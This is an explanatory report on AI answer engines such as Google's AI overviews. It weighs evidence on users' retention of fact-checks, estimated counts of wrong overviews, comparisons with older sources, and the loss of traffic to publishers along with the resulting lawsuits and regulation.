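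People who rely on a chatbot to check claims may also do worse later than people who search for themselves. In *Althea* (2026), people judged whether claims were true. Some used a fact-checking chatbot built for research, some searched for themselves, and others formed a control group. The chatbot's users did well at first, but at a follow-up they judged only about 58% of claims correctly, compared with 77.1% for those who had searched for themselves and 49.3% for the control group. A poor chatbot does not explain the gap between its users and the searchers, because on ten of the claims it had matched or beaten Perplexity, ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. People who find and weigh the evidence themselves probably remember it longer or develop better habits of checking.

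Forgetting an answer harms a voter who follows a dispute for months, but not a customer who needs a returns deadline only once. Bink and colleagues also cite work by Yang and colleagues in which people with a chatbot beside their search results learned more, as measured immediately after the task. An answer engine can therefore leave people better informed that day but worse informed later than if they had searched for themselves. The experiments are too few, and their questions too unusual, to support a general conclusion.

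### How many wrong answers Google shows

Press reports on Oumi's audit said that Google was giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. This calculation works only if every search produces an overview, which is far from true.

| Share of searches with an overview | Where the share comes from | Wrong overviews an hour, if 9% are wrong |
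|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumption behind the press figure | 51 million |
| 42% | Agarwal and Sen, people's own searches, early 2026 | 22 million |
| 18% | Pew, people's own searches, March 2025 | 9 million |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending searches, spring 2026 | 7 million |

The lowest figure, about 7 million, combines a rate from trending searches, which are seldom phrased as questions, with a rate from the obscure facts in Oumi's test. Neither sample is representative. Agarwal and Sen's 42% comes from real searches and better reflects what Americans see at their computers, but it may not hold for phones or other countries. The error rate on ordinary searches may also be well below 9%. If it were 3%, a 42% share would again give about 7 million. The true total could easily be several times higher or lower than that.

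A wrong overview also doesn't always lead to a false belief, because some people ignore it, already know the right answer or look further. In Bink and colleagues' trial, 43% of those who saw a false overview still answered correctly, though some of them must have guessed, since the question was yes or no.

### What the answers replaced

Even an exact total could not show whether answer engines make people worse informed, because that also depends on how often people were wrong before. Suppose people ask an answer engine 100 million questions and it gets 8% wrong.

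| Error rate of the source people used before | False answers before | False answers now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 million | 8 million | 3 million more |
| 12% | 12 million | 8 million | 4 million fewer |

Two of the trials give a rough idea of the old error rate. In Bink and colleagues' study, 34% of the people given ordinary links got the medical question wrong. In *Althea*, about 23% of those who searched for themselves were wrong at the follow-up. Both rates are far above 12%, but the comparison may be too kind to answer engines, because researchers had picked the questions and some were hard to answer from search results. In Bink and colleagues' study, the short extracts under the links gave a plain "yes" about twice as often as a plain "no", although "no" was right for two of the three treatments. Participants also preferred to click results that said "yes".

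This 34% can't be compared directly with the 9% of overviews that Oumi found wrong, because it measures what people concluded after searching, and Oumi's figure measures the accuracy of the text on the screen. People can misread or disbelieve a correct overview, so a fair comparison would measure their conclusions in both cases.

Questions that people would not otherwise have asked need to be counted separately, because the engine's answers to them don't replace answers from an older source. If 20 million of the 100 million questions are new, the engine replaces an older source for only 80 million. If the older source was wrong 12% of the time and the engine is wrong 8% of the time, people get 3.2 million fewer false answers to those 80 million questions. The new questions add 18.4 million right answers and 1.6 million false ones.

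Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches between people who saw overviews and people who did not, which suggests that overviews rarely prompt extra questions, at least within two weeks. This is consistent with Google's claim that most AI Mode queries are additional, since people are more likely to ask follow-up questions in a conversation than after reading a box above the search results.

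### Whether publishers will keep supplying the sources

If answer engines take away the visits that pay for the pages they use, their answers may get worse even as the models improve. The loss of visits is well established. Overviews cut clicks to other websites by 38% where they appear, but Agarwal and Sen saw them on only 42% of searches, so across all searches Google sends other websites about 16% fewer visits than it otherwise would. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates a similar loss of about 15% for English Wikipedia articles. It compares them with articles in other languages, which overviews presumably had not affected, so something else that changed for English articles at the same time could explain part of the fall.

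The losses publishers report vary widely. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next, an association of publishers, in which the typical member received 10% fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. The music site Stereogum blamed overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after its traffic fell by 90%.

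Such cases show how bad the damage can be, but overviews are not always the main cause. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google introduced overviews to American users in May 2024, two years into that period, so part of the fall must have had other causes.

According to PPC Land, Google executive Nick Fox said in May 2025 that "the web is thriving", and his colleague Liz Reid argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. If overviews mostly removed worthless visits, the extra visits people made without them should have been of lower quality. But Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people with and without overviews in how often they went straight back to Google, how often they left within ten seconds or how long they stayed. Overviews reduced visits to publishers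 without reducing clicks on Google's own advertisements.

Publishers have turned to courts and regulators. Penske Media sued Google in the United States in September 2025, alleging that the company forces publishers to supply material for its AI systems without payment while reducing their traffic. In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work and YouTube videos for AI without fair pay or a workable way to refuse. British competition authorities have proposed letting publishers keep their material out of Google's AI summaries.

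A right to refuse would help publishers bargain, but it could also make overviews less accurate. If the most careful newspapers withdrew their pages, the generator would have to rely on the rest. Paying publishers avoids that problem. OpenAI signed licensing deals with the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023 and with News Corp in 2024. But a large publisher has far more to offer than a travel blog, so licensing may do little for the small specialist sites that often have the only page on an obscure question.

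The evidence of lost visits is much stronger than the evidence that fewer good sources will result. Job cuts and closures reduce what publishers can write, but some of the lost pages may have repeated information available elsewhere. Wikipedia's writers are volunteers, so lost advertising doesn't affect them, but a smaller audience might. A 2011 study by Michael Zhang and Feng Zhu found that after China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, contributors to the Chinese edition who still had access wrote about 43% less. The block removed fellow contributors as well as readers and was far more drastic than a 15% fall in visits, so the study shows only that volunteers respond to the size of their community.

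The sources that Google cites have not clearly become less credible so far. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were still more credible on average than the rest of the first page of results. Their audit covers only 40 days, but researchers could repeat it each year to see whether the cited sites become less credible or more questions lack a good page to cite.
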